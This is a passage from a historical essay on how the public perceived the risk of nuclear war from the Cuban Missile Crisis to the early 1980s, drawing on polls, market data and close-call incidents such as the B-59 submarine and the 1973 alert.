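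American spy planes found the missile sites in mid-October. Kennedy and his advisers argued in secret for most of a week about whether to bomb them, invade the island or do something milder. On 22 October Kennedy told the country about the missiles on television, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade to keep further weapons out. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. The public knew about the crisis for the last seven of its thirteen days.

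Cuba was already on people's minds before the speech, and the crisis made it more prominent. In August, fewer than 2% of the answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem concerned Cuba. By late September, after Kennedy had revealed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles there and the Senate had authorised the use of force, 24% did. A poll taken from 19 to 24 October put the figure at 25%, but Gallup had started interviewing three days before the speech, so some of the answers came too early to reflect it. In November the figure was 31%, and foreign affairs as a whole made up 72% of all answers, up from 35% in June. Smith finds higher figures only in the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

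People also understood that the blockade might lead to war. On 24 October a reporter in Hazleton, a Pennsylvania coal town, stopped more than twenty people in the street. Most of them saw this risk and supported Kennedy's action anyway, according to the newspaper story reproduced in Wynning History's *Interviews with Coal Region residents during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2024). Gallup had reached 553 adults within hours of the speech, and 84% of them approved of the blockade. All 553 had heard or watched the speech, according to Gallup's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), so they had just listened to the president's side of the argument.

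### Two towns in Illinois

Fear of war probably peaked in the last week of October, but Smith found no national data to confirm it. The best evidence comes from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago. In March 1962 NORC had interviewed people in four small Illinois communities for a study of happiness. Between 27 October and 4 November it reinterviewed 547 people in the most prosperous and the poorest of the four, so it could compare their answers with those they had given before the crisis.

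| On people's minds in the past week | Spring 1962 | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb or fallout | 27% | 65% |
| Death | 37% | 29% |
| Health | 67% | 52% |
| Money | 87% | 76% |
| Growing old | 41% | 28% |

The crisis displaced other worries, but surprisingly few people said they worried about dying. When NORC asked what had bothered people most during the week, 41% mentioned Cuba, but fewer than 3% mentioned surviving a war. The share who reported feeling nervous barely changed, from 51% to 54%. Among drinkers, 21% said they had drunk more than usual and 4% said less. The share who called themselves very happy rose from 23% to 28%.

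Only 11.5% of respondents had changed their behavior because of Cuba, and about 4% had taken any step to protect themselves. 45% said the crisis had lowered the chances of war with the Soviet Union, while 28% said it had raised them. Even so, 38% expected a war within the next few years.

These results show much less alarm than most memories of the week. Smith quotes a Harvard professor who said his students were "literally scared for their lives", and a man whose parents moved his bed into their room because it might be their last night alive. Pollard (1982), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons*, describes shoppers stampeding supermarkets "here and there" for canned food. The results and these accounts could both be accurate. If 4% of American adults had taken precautions, that would have been more than four million people, enough to empty the shelves in many supermarkets.

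But two small communities in Illinois don't represent the country. Their residents had less reason than people in Chicago or Washington to think a missile was aimed at them, and NORC reinterviewed fewer than half of the people it had first spoken to there. The timing is a bigger problem, because only the first day of interviewing came before Khrushchev backed down. Most people therefore described their fear after the reason for it had gone, and more than half said they were less worried than when they had first heard the news. The study is better evidence of what people did than of how frightened they had been, since people are unlikely to forget within a week that they filled a cellar with food.

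The lack of precautions doesn't show that people thought war was unlikely, either. They may have thought nothing they could do would help, as Fiske argued about the public of the 1980s. In a national NORC survey in January 1963, 41% picked fallout shelters as the least important of eight issues facing the country, while 24% picked the danger of world war as the most important.

### The stock market

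Investors had money at stake, so their reaction may be a better guide to fear than interviews. On 23 October, the day after Kennedy's speech, the Dow Jones industrial average fell 10.54 points, its biggest drop in four months, according to Time (1962). People also sold shares in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg. Gold reached its highest price of the year in London, and speculators bid up sugar, grain, copper and rubber because they expected shortages.

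The fall in share prices was brief. According to Novel Investor, an investment blog, the market as a whole fell 2.67% and then rose 3.22% the next day. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) notes that share prices had recovered most of their losses before the crisis was over. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) reports that American shares had fallen further on several days that May and June, when there was no nuclear crisis, and that Mexican shares rose on 23 October.

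Burdekin and Siklos nevertheless argue that the threat of war did affect prices. Looking at the worst 1% of daily returns, they found that greater uncertainty was associated with larger falls in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They had no separate measure of uncertainty from the time, so they inferred it from how erratic share prices were. Their result therefore links larger falls to erratic prices, but does not show that investors feared a nuclear war.

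Share prices might barely move even if investors were terrified, because selling shares offers no protection against all-out nuclear war. The cash from the sale would be worthless too, and nobody would be left to pay out on a bet that prices would fall. It only makes sense for investors to prepare for peace or a limited war, so prices mostly reflect those outcomes. Burdekin and Siklos point out that even in 1940, when France and Poland faced extinction as independent states, their main share indices fell by less than 25% from their peaks. The rush into gold and grain also makes more sense as preparation for a long conventional war than for annihilation.

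Birth rates may also reflect public fear during the crisis. Raschky and Wang, cited by Burdekin and Siklos, found that fertility rose nine months later in states closer to Cuba, by nearly 0.2 children per thousand women in Florida. Raschky and Wang suggest that people who think they may die soon care less about the future. But the rise was small, and it could also have happened because couples stayed at home to follow the news.

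### Weapons the Americans did not know about

American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were 43,000. It also missed the tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on a battlefield, that had come with the longer-range missiles. Burdekin and Siklos, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, compare the power of these tactical weapons to that of the Hiroshima bomb. Kennedy and his advisers were therefore discussing an invasion without knowing that the defenders had nuclear weapons to use against a landing.

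Historians disagree about whether the defenders would have used their nuclear weapons. Burdekin and Siklos write as if it were certain. The historian Sergey Radchenko is much more cautious in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The case that the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev, could use the weapons on his own authority depends on draft instructions dated 8 September, which nobody signed or sent. On 22 October Moscow explicitly forbade him to use any nuclear weapons, and it repeated the order afterwards. Radchenko concludes that Pliyev probably never had the authority, but stresses the uncertainty and how much depends on it. Moscow would probably not have kept repeating the order if it had been sure that its procedures would work.

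Moscow would also have found it harder to enforce an order once American troops were ashore. Pliyev's men had the weapons with them, and they might have lost contact with Moscow or been close to defeat. Historians cannot determine from documents what they would have done.

### The submarine B-59

The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. On 27 October American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping small practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but nobody had told the submarine commanders, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016).

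There are two main accounts of what happened next. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) prints the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. Orlov says the submarine was still under water when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all." In his account, Savitsky then calmed down, talked to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

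The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different version, mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. In it, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and cannon fire close to the boat. Thinking war had begun, he called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

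Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but in his only public talk on the subject, in 1997, he did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in the decision. He said that a captain in Savitsky's position might have dived by instinct and taken the firing to mean war. Peace News compared Orlov's recollections with those of two other officers from B-59 and found that all three recalled Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged, which supports Orlov's account of the timing. It is also possible that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo twice.

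It isn't clear how many people could have stopped him. Lewis and Aghlani write that the submarines had authority to launch without central command. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says that the officers were supposed to check with Moscow first, which was hard to do from a diesel submarine under attack. Peace News says that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers.

Historians disagree just as widely about the incident. In a passage from his book, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), Plokhy describes the American sailors as "moments away" from death. Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions causing a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

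Plokhy is writing about the torpedo and Radchenko about a war, so their judgements are partly about different things. For the torpedo to lead to nuclear war, the crew would have had to load and fire it, and American leaders would have had to respond to the loss of several ships with nuclear weapons. If, purely for illustration, there was a one in twenty chance of firing and a one in four chance that firing led to nuclear war, the combined chance was one in eighty, or 1.25%. That is small, but it is higher than the top of Hellman's range for the danger from crises over Cuba in a whole year, and it would have come from one submarine in one night.

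The accounts do agree that a frightened captain wanted the torpedo made ready because he misread what the Americans were doing. In the model by Baum and colleagues, a state wrongly believes it is under attack, but here one man with a nuclear weapon made that mistake.

The public learned of none of this for more than 30 years. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they wrote for Moscow that December. Mozgovoi first published Orlov's story in a Russian newspaper in 1995, and it became widely known only after a conference in Havana in 2002.

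### The stray U-2 and a false warning

A second dangerous incident on 27 October became public almost at once. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to chase it, but it got away. Khrushchev complained about the flight in his message to Kennedy of 28 October, which Moscow broadcast. He said such a flight could have pushed the Soviet Union to "a fateful step", because its air defences might have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Anyone who read the full message could see how an accident might have started a war, but most people had more reason to remember it for ending the crisis.

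Another warning came in November, when the public was already relaxing. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code for announcing an imminent Soviet attack. Lewis and Aghlani describe how Gervase Cowell, the head of the British intelligence station in Moscow, received the coded calls. Cowell guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken the code. He disobeyed his instructions to alert London or Washington, so the false warning went no further.

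### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy put the odds that the crisis would end in war at "between one in three and even", according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016), which takes the figure from the political scientist Graham Allison. His estimate falls within the 10% to 50% range Hellman used for the last step of his calculation. It is also far more alarming than anything in the Illinois interviews, but the two are hard to compare because Kennedy was describing the crisis while it lasted and most of the people in Illinois were looking back on it.

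Kennedy's remarks at the time were gloomy too. On 26 October he said he doubted that diplomacy would work. The alternative, he said, was an air strike and probably an invasion, during which the missiles might be fired. The same day, he told the State Department to prepare a civil government for an occupied Cuba.

Kennedy's odds were still a guess, made without a good deal of information. He didn't know about the tactical weapons, the true number of Soviet troops or the torpedo on B-59, all of which should have raised his estimate. He also couldn't know how badly Khrushchev wanted to avoid a war, which should have lowered it. Radchenko finds no sign that Soviet leaders meant to launch a nuclear strike on the United States from Cuba, and Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at one. The later evidence suggests that a deliberate Soviet attack was less likely than Kennedy feared and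 that an unintended war was more likely.

Stigler thinks the alarm over the missiles was misplaced. The Soviet Union had 3,322 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 45,000 in 1986. If the United States could live with the larger number, it could have lived with a few dozen missiles in Cuba. This is a reasonable argument about the missiles, but it doesn't mean the crisis was any less dangerous. It implies that most of the danger came from the confrontation over the missiles, which Kennedy chose to begin while believing that it might well end in war.

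### Would an invasion have meant all-out war?

A month before the crisis, Gallup asked Americans whether sending troops to overthrow Castro was likely to bring "an all-out war between the United States and Russia". Smith reports that 51% said it was and 37% said it was not, while Gallup's own page gives 50% and 36%. The respondents did not know about the nuclear missiles, let alone the tactical weapons.

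Later evidence supports their belief that an invasion would have been extremely dangerous. American troops would have met four times as many Soviet soldiers as their commanders expected, so a large battle between the two superpowers would have been almost certain. All-out war would have required further steps. Either Pliyev or one of his officers would have had to use a nuclear weapon, probably against orders, or Khrushchev would have had to respond to his army's defeat in Cuba by attacking somewhere else, such as Berlin. Both governments would then have had to fail to stop the escalation. Each step was plausible, but nobody has shown that the whole sequence was more likely than not.

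The public may have reached a sound judgement through simple reasoning that required no secret intelligence. An invasion would kill Russians, and Americans had heard for fifteen years that a war with Russia would be nuclear. Officials who relied on detailed estimates of Soviet forces in Cuba had more information, but some of it was badly wrong.

People who thought all-out war likely were also less likely to want an invasion of Cuba (19%, compared with 36% of those who thought war unlikely). Some may have called war likely because they already opposed an invasion. Still, only 10% of the public in September wanted to bomb Cuba, invade it or take similar action, so Kennedy was under little popular pressure to do so. Gallup's editors thought the blockade was popular because it let the country do something about Cuba without going to war. This is a plausible case of fear making war less likely,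 as Wellerstein suggests it can, although there is no evidence that Kennedy chose the blockade because of the polls.

### Britain and France

A superpower war would very probably have spread to Western Europe, yet the British and the French reacted differently. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, the political scientist Pelopidas (2017) studied the French experience using material that earlier scholars had not examined. He writes in the European Leadership Network's *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis with humility* that British elites knew how vulnerable their country was and saw that the crisis could escalate to all-out nuclear war, while the French "barely experienced fear of nuclear war" and mainly reacted with silence.

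The French had other concerns. The war in Algeria had ended only a few months earlier, and on 28 October, the day Khrushchev backed down, France held a referendum on whether voters should elect the president directly. Some in France saw the crisis as a learning experience for the American and Soviet leaders.

Britain may have been in somewhat more danger than France, because Soviet planners would have wanted to destroy its nuclear forces early. Lewis and Aghlani report that 59 of the 60 Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain were ready to fire within 15 minutes, and that British bombers carried their full nuclear loads. But France belonged to the same alliance and lay within range of the same Soviet missiles, so the difference in danger can hardly explain why one public was alarmed and the other silent. Differences in what people were paying attention to explain this better.

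Pelopidas's evidence comes from archives, interviews and publications, not from polls, so it could miss people who were frightened but didn't write about it. The evidence is stronger on how the French later remembered the crisis. In a talk described in the Wilson Center's *Retrospective Illusions*, he argues that French memory largely overlooks the luck that many historians now think helped prevent a war. He also suspects that later writers distorted what President de Gaulle said at the time. If the French were hardly afraid in 1962, they had little reason afterwards to ask how close war had been.

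### Relief

In April 1963 Gallup asked again whether the country was likely to get into another world war within five years. The share saying yes was 24%, down from 53% in September 1961, and 58% said no, the highest share in the series. Five percent expected a war within a year, a record low.

The crisis can't explain the whole fall. Gallup had not asked the five-year question for nineteen months, and the separate question about "much danger" shows that fear was already declining before the missiles arrived. People were still paying attention. In December 53% expected 1963 to be a troubled year, and in February 59% still called Cuba a serious threat to world peace. But after the most dangerous episode of the nuclear age, Americans expected war about as little as they had in the late 1950s.

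There was a good case for relief, since both leaders had faced the possibility of nuclear war and stepped back from it. Radchenko argues that the experience made Khrushchev less willing to gamble, and that it led to a direct line between Moscow and Washington and then to the test ban treaty of August 1963. On this view, the people who told Gallup in April that war had become less likely were right, although neither agreement existed yet.

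Survival itself was much weaker grounds for confidence. Suppose someone had thought before October that a crisis of this kind was equally likely to carry a 5% chance of nuclear war or a 40% chance, which averages 22.5%. The world would get through the safer kind 95% of the time and the more dangerous kind 60% of the time. After one peaceful ending, the probability that such crises are of the dangerous kind falls from 50% to

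0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) = 39%

and the estimated chance of war in the next one falls from 22.5% to about 18.5%. A single lucky outcome and a single safe one look the same from outside, so the lesson should have been a modest one. And people had also just learned that such a crisis could arise within months of a calm summer, which was a reason to expect more of them.

Both governments also misled the public about how the crisis ended by keeping secret Kennedy's agreement to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey. Americans thought Khrushchev had backed down because Kennedy stood firm. Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61% to 74%, and in December more people expected Soviet power to decline in the coming year than to grow, the only time that happened between 1960 and 1980. Early histories, many by Kennedy's associates, also credited his firmness. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis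 at 60*, traces how historians have since moved from a story of brilliant crisis management to one of a dangerous draw, reached through miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck. Americans in 1963 had good reason to think that both leaders wanted to avoid another such crisis, but they could not have known how much of the last one had been outside the leaders' control.

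## 1963–1978: Attention fell while arsenals grew

On 24 September 1963, the US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Washington journalist I. F. Stone, who was not known for optimism, wrote that "peace has broken out". Within about two years, Americans had largely stopped discussing nuclear weapons.

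Boyer documents how far public attention to nuclear war fell. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem dropped from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965, and nuclear war soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. American magazines ran far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and authors wrote far fewer science-fiction stories about nuclear war. The Student Peace Union, a campus group founded in 1959, had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

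These figures may exaggerate the fall, because it is unclear which question produced the 64%. A 1969 Gallup poll is stronger evidence. Gallup asked people for the "two or three most important problems", so they could name nuclear war as well as a more immediate worry. Vietnam came up in 63% of the answers and the danger of nuclear war in 2%.

All of this measures how much attention people paid to nuclear war, not how likely they thought it was. Smith's series on expectations of war ends in 1965, and there is little evidence of them after that. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast on 9 November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

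### Why attention fell

The idea of psychic numbing, which Fiske doubted, came from the Yale psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and became a widely accepted explanation. After interviewing survivors of Hiroshima, Lifton concluded that they had carried on by deadening their feelings. He then extended the idea to everyone who lives under the threat of nuclear war. He argued that people can accept their own deaths partly because they expect something to outlast them, such as their children, their work or nature. Nuclear war could destroy all of these, and he believed people find this so hard to face that they stop responding to the threat.

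Boyer objects that numbing alone cannot explain why protest declined, because the bomb was just as terrible in 1960, when thousands marched against it, as in 1970, when few people did. He makes the same objection to the theory that the Pentagon and its contractors lulled the public, because both had been powerful since the early 1950s. He still thinks numbing is real, but he treats it as a tendency that politics and culture can strengthen or overcome, so he looks for what changed after 1963.

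One change was a series of treaties. By 1975, 106 nations had signed the test ban and 99 had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The signing ceremonies looked like progress, but a researcher in Stockholm pointed out that neither side had given up a weapons system except to replace it with a newer one.

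Nuclear weapons also became harder to picture. Once American and Soviet tests moved underground, they no longer produced mushroom clouds or frightening stories about fallout in milk. Testing continued after people stopped noticing it. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, though the comparison is a little unfair because a moratorium had stopped American testing for almost three of the earlier five years.

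Civilian nuclear power gave people something more pleasant to associate with the atom. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and power stations in "park-like settings". He once gave a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" without mentioning weapons. Boyer suggests that these images partly offset the frightening ones. His evidence comes mostly from officials, experts and magazines, so it is a weak guide to what ordinary people felt.

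Nuclear strategy became the work of a small group of civilian experts who used computer simulations and game theory. Few outsiders could follow their debates, but the version that reached the public was reassuring. In 1967 Defense Secretary McNamara explained that the weapons were meant to deter war, because neither side would attack if it was certain that the other could destroy it in return. Anyone who accepted this could see a large arsenal as protection.

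Boyer's last explanation is the Vietnam War and the student movement around it. Vietnam was killing people every day, while nuclear war was only a possibility. At a July 1966 board meeting, SANE put disarmament ninth on an agenda whose other items were all about Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 it dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical campus group, neglected the issue partly because it thought the officials running the country were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war without pressure from protesters. Its organisers in poor neighbourhoods also found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about nuclear war.

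Some of these explanations come too late to account for the initial fall. The Student Peace Union collapsed in the spring of 1964, but the major escalation in Vietnam began in February 1965, and McNamara gave his speech on deterrence in 1967. Civilian nuclear power gained momentum only in the middle of the decade. These developments probably helped to keep attention low. The treaty, the end of visible tests and the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis fit the timing of the initial fall better. However, at least one student group, at the University of Wisconsin, had already turned from nuclear weapons to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963.

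Relief about fallout can't be the whole explanation either. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament also faded in the mid-1960s, although it had wanted much more than a test ban. Its supporters may have felt safer from war or thought Vietnam was more urgent.

### Reasons to feel safer

People had good reasons to think that nuclear war had become less likely. The teletype hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Americans used it to explain that aircraft heading for a damaged American ship were not joining the fighting. American engineers also began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with locks that required a code. The locks made it harder for a rogue officer or a thief to use a weapon, but they could not stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch.

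Most importantly, the superpowers went almost eleven years without another crisis like Berlin or Cuba. In the model by Baum and colleagues, fewer crises reduce the danger from both deliberate first strikes and false alarms.

Even so, the period was less peaceful than most Americans thought. The table shows how much of the danger they could have known about.

| Event | Known at the time | Learned later |
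|---|---|---|
| Solar storm, May 1967 | The storm, but not the military response | Detailed account of the response in 2016 |
| Soviet-Chinese clashes, 1969 | The fighting and reports of a possible Soviet strike | American documents published in 2001 |
| American alert, October 1969 | Nothing | First reported in 1983, main file released in 2002 |
| American alert, October 1973 | The alert, within hours | That Nixon was asleep and Brezhnev was bluffing |

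### The solar storm of 1967

On 23 May 1967 the Sun gave off the largest burst of radio noise recorded in the twentieth century. It reached all three stations of the American missile-warning system, in Alaska, Greenland and England, and officers mistook the interference for jamming. Commanders regarded jamming on that scale as a possible act of war.

Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues conclude in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* that the Air Force readied bombers for takeoff. At the air defence headquarters in Colorado, a small team of solar forecasters persuaded commanders that the Sun had probably caused the radio disruption, and the bombers stayed on the ground. The Air Force had set up the forecasting centre less than two years earlier, with one forecaster and one observer.

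The evidence for how close this came to disaster is thin. Knipp and colleagues rely partly on the memories of people who were there, including some of the paper's co-authors, and on tributes to the forecasters' commander after his death. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, there are no detailed records of what each bomber base did, although some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway. The forecasters may well have prevented a disaster, but they also had reason to remember their part as decisive.

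Knipp and colleagues also argue that the storm might have prevented a radio recall of the bombers, and that crews had orders to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. But Fryklund reported in 1962 that bombers would turn back unless they received a further order, in which case losing radio contact would have brought them home. The greater danger was probably that Soviet leaders would see hundreds of bombers taking off and prepare to strike first.

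### Two nuclear alerts in October 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a disputed river island in March 1969, and by the summer Soviet officials were hinting at an attack on China's nuclear sites. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike. The hints could also have been a bluff to get China to negotiate.

China's leaders took the threat seriously. They put their small nuclear force on full alert and had left Beijing by October, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). It was the only time China has ever put its nuclear force on full alert. The nuclear crisis ended when border talks opened that month.

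Americans could read about much of this in the newspapers. In late August the *Washington Post* reported that Moscow might be considering strikes on China's nuclear sites. Some American officials speculated about the same thing in documents collected by the National Security Archive (2001). But few Americans named nuclear war as a national problem in polls, perhaps because they thought of it mainly as a war with the Soviet Union. The Chinese public was much more alarmed, and the government had people digging air-raid shelters in the cities.

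President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces in the same month. The alert lasted from 13 to 30 October, according to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the 'Madman'* (2023). On 15 October, opponents of the Vietnam War held one of the largest protests in American history without knowing that the alert was under way.

*Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes how the Air Force loaded extra bombers with nuclear weapons while the Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. From 26 October, nuclear-armed bombers flew circuits over eastern Alaska. The Air Force had stopped routine flights of this kind the year before, after a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. The Pentagon did not tell its commanders what the alert was for.

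Burr and Kimball think Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to fear that he might do something reckless, so that they would press North Vietnam to make peace. He called this his "madman theory". The State Department's historians found "no definitive explanation" in the records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, but the Vietnam explanation has better support. On 17 October Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was sending signals around the world to "jar" the Soviet Union and North Vietnam.

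The alert was probably less dangerous than it sounds. Planners looked for steps that Moscow would notice without being alarmed, and they rejected extra spy flights near the Soviet Union because they risked an incident. An American assessment published by the National Security Archive found no sign of acute Soviet concern. Still, Nixon was sending an ambiguous nuclear signal to a government already in a nuclear crisis with China, and Moscow might have misread an accident over Alaska.

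### The alert of October 1973

The public learned of the next alert almost immediately. In October 1973 Israel, armed by the United States, was at war with Egypt and Syria, armed by the Soviet Union. Israel went on fighting after a ceasefire and surrounded an Egyptian army. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, had secretly told the Israelis that they could breach the ceasefire, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003).

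On the evening of 24 October, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history, gives the fullest account of what followed. Kissinger and a few other officials met without Nixon, because his aides thought he was too distraught over the Watergate scandal to be woken. Shortly before midnight they put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, the highest level of readiness since the Cuban crisis. The Air Force prepared more than a thousand aircraft.

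The officials thought Brezhnev was exploiting Nixon's weakness and might be about to send troops. But Brezhnev had added the threat as a bluff. The Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene, and its leaders barely understood Watergate. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues urged him to mobilise in response to the alert, but he decided to ignore it and let Nixon "cool down". If he had mobilised, both superpowers would have been preparing for a war that neither wanted.

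Kissinger had hoped to keep the alert quiet, but he heard about it on the radio the next morning. The *New York Times* explained the five levels of readiness to its readers (Burr 2009). The public heard conflicting accounts of how serious the crisis had been. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told reporters that the two countries had been "very far away from a confrontation". Nixon, who was fighting to stay in office, called it the most difficult crisis since 1962. Critics suspected that the administration had ordered the alert to distract people from Watergate.

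Little evidence suggests that the alert revived public concern. Boyer quotes several writers from 1975 and 1976 who complained that hardly anyone thought about nuclear war any more. People who dismissed the alert were probably wrong about why officials had ordered it, but they were roughly right about Soviet intentions. They could not have known how badly each side had misread the other.

### Larger arsenals

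By approximate modern estimates, the number of Soviet warheads rose about sixfold between 1963 and 1978, while the American stockpile peaked in 1967 and then shrank, partly because the military retired older weapons.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1973 | 28,000 | 16,000 |
| 1978 | 24,000 | 25,000 |

For Americans, the more important change was that many more of these weapons could reach them. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen long-range missiles on land during the Cuban crisis, but SALT I allowed it to keep about 1,600. The Soviet Union had already been within reach of many American weapons for years. By the mid-1960s, American planners wanted to be able to kill a third of its population, more than 70 million people, and destroy a third of its industry, even after a Soviet first strike.

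Both countries also began to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States first deployed such missiles in 1970, and SALT I did not restrict them because it limited launchers, not warheads. They would make a war more destructive and could also make one more likely. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying an enemy missile in its silo, 100 missiles with one warhead each can destroy 50 enemy missiles, while 100 with three warheads each can destroy 150. In a crisis, each side therefore has more to gain by firing first and more to lose by waiting. Missile submarines reduced the incentive to fire first, because an attacker could not expect to find them all.

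The arms race was public knowledge, although exact stockpile numbers were secret. McNamara warned publicly of its "mad momentum" in 1967, and the press gave the Senate's 1969 debate over missile defence a good deal of coverage. Lack of information therefore explains much less of the public's indifference to the growing arsenals than of its failure to react to the solar storm or Nixon's secret alert.

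The calm was justified only if the chance of war had fallen enough to offset the growth in the harm it would do. If a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s would have killed three times as many Americans as one in 1962, the yearly chance of war had to fall by two thirds to keep expected deaths the same. It may well have fallen that far from its level during the Berlin and Cuban crises, but it is much less likely to have fallen that far from its level in a calmer year such as 1959, when far more Americans were worried about war than in the mid-1970s. Americans had good reason to think nuclear war was less likely than in 1962, but not to stop counting it among the country's most important problems.

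## 1979–1984: Public alarm returns

In the spring of 1976, 7% of male American high school seniors said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war. By the spring of 1982, 31% did, and the share who never worried had dropped from 20% to less than 5%. Girls' answers changed about as much. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, takes these figures from a survey of more than 16,000 students a year and describes the rise as steady, so worry was probably growing before the crises of 1979 and 1980.

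Many adults were also worried by 1982. Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* reports that in April of that year, 48% told Gallup the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, while 45% thought it unlikely. At the end of 1983, 52% gave a world war at least an even chance within ten years. In March 1951, during the Korean War, 76% had expected a world war within five years. The questions differed, but people should be more likely to expect a war within ten years than within five, so Americans probably thought war less likely in the early 1980s than in 1951.

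Adults were still more likely to try to put nuclear war out of their minds than to worry about it often. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) cites a Newsweek poll from the autumn of 1981 in which 18% said they often thought and worried about nuclear war, while 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. In March 1982 the figures were 19% and 49%.

### What set off the alarm

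*American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* reports that Americans' concern about Russia and communism rose continuously from the early 1970s, as détente, the easing of tension that had produced SALT I, broke down. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate shelved a second arms treaty. Americans tended to think President Carter was too soft on Moscow and at first preferred Ronald Reagan's harder line.

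Many Europeans feared that the superpowers might fight a nuclear war in Europe and spare their own territory. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands from 1983, unless talks with Moscow removed the need for them. Some of the American missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

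American officials added to the alarm by talking as if a nuclear war could be fought and survived. In October 1981 Reagan told reporters that he could imagine armies using nuclear weapons on a battlefield without setting off an all-out war. A few months later the *Los Angeles Times* published remarks by a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, who thought most Americans could survive if they dug holes and covered them with doors and earth. In May 1982 the *New York Times* reported on a secret Pentagon plan for prevailing in a long nuclear war. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes surveys in which Americans, by contrast, thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange.

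These remarks cannot have started the alarm, because the students' worry was rising years before Reagan took office, but they were useful to campaigners. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group, held public meetings about what a bomb would do to the audience's own city. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to understand, and local groups across the country took it up.

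### The freeze campaign

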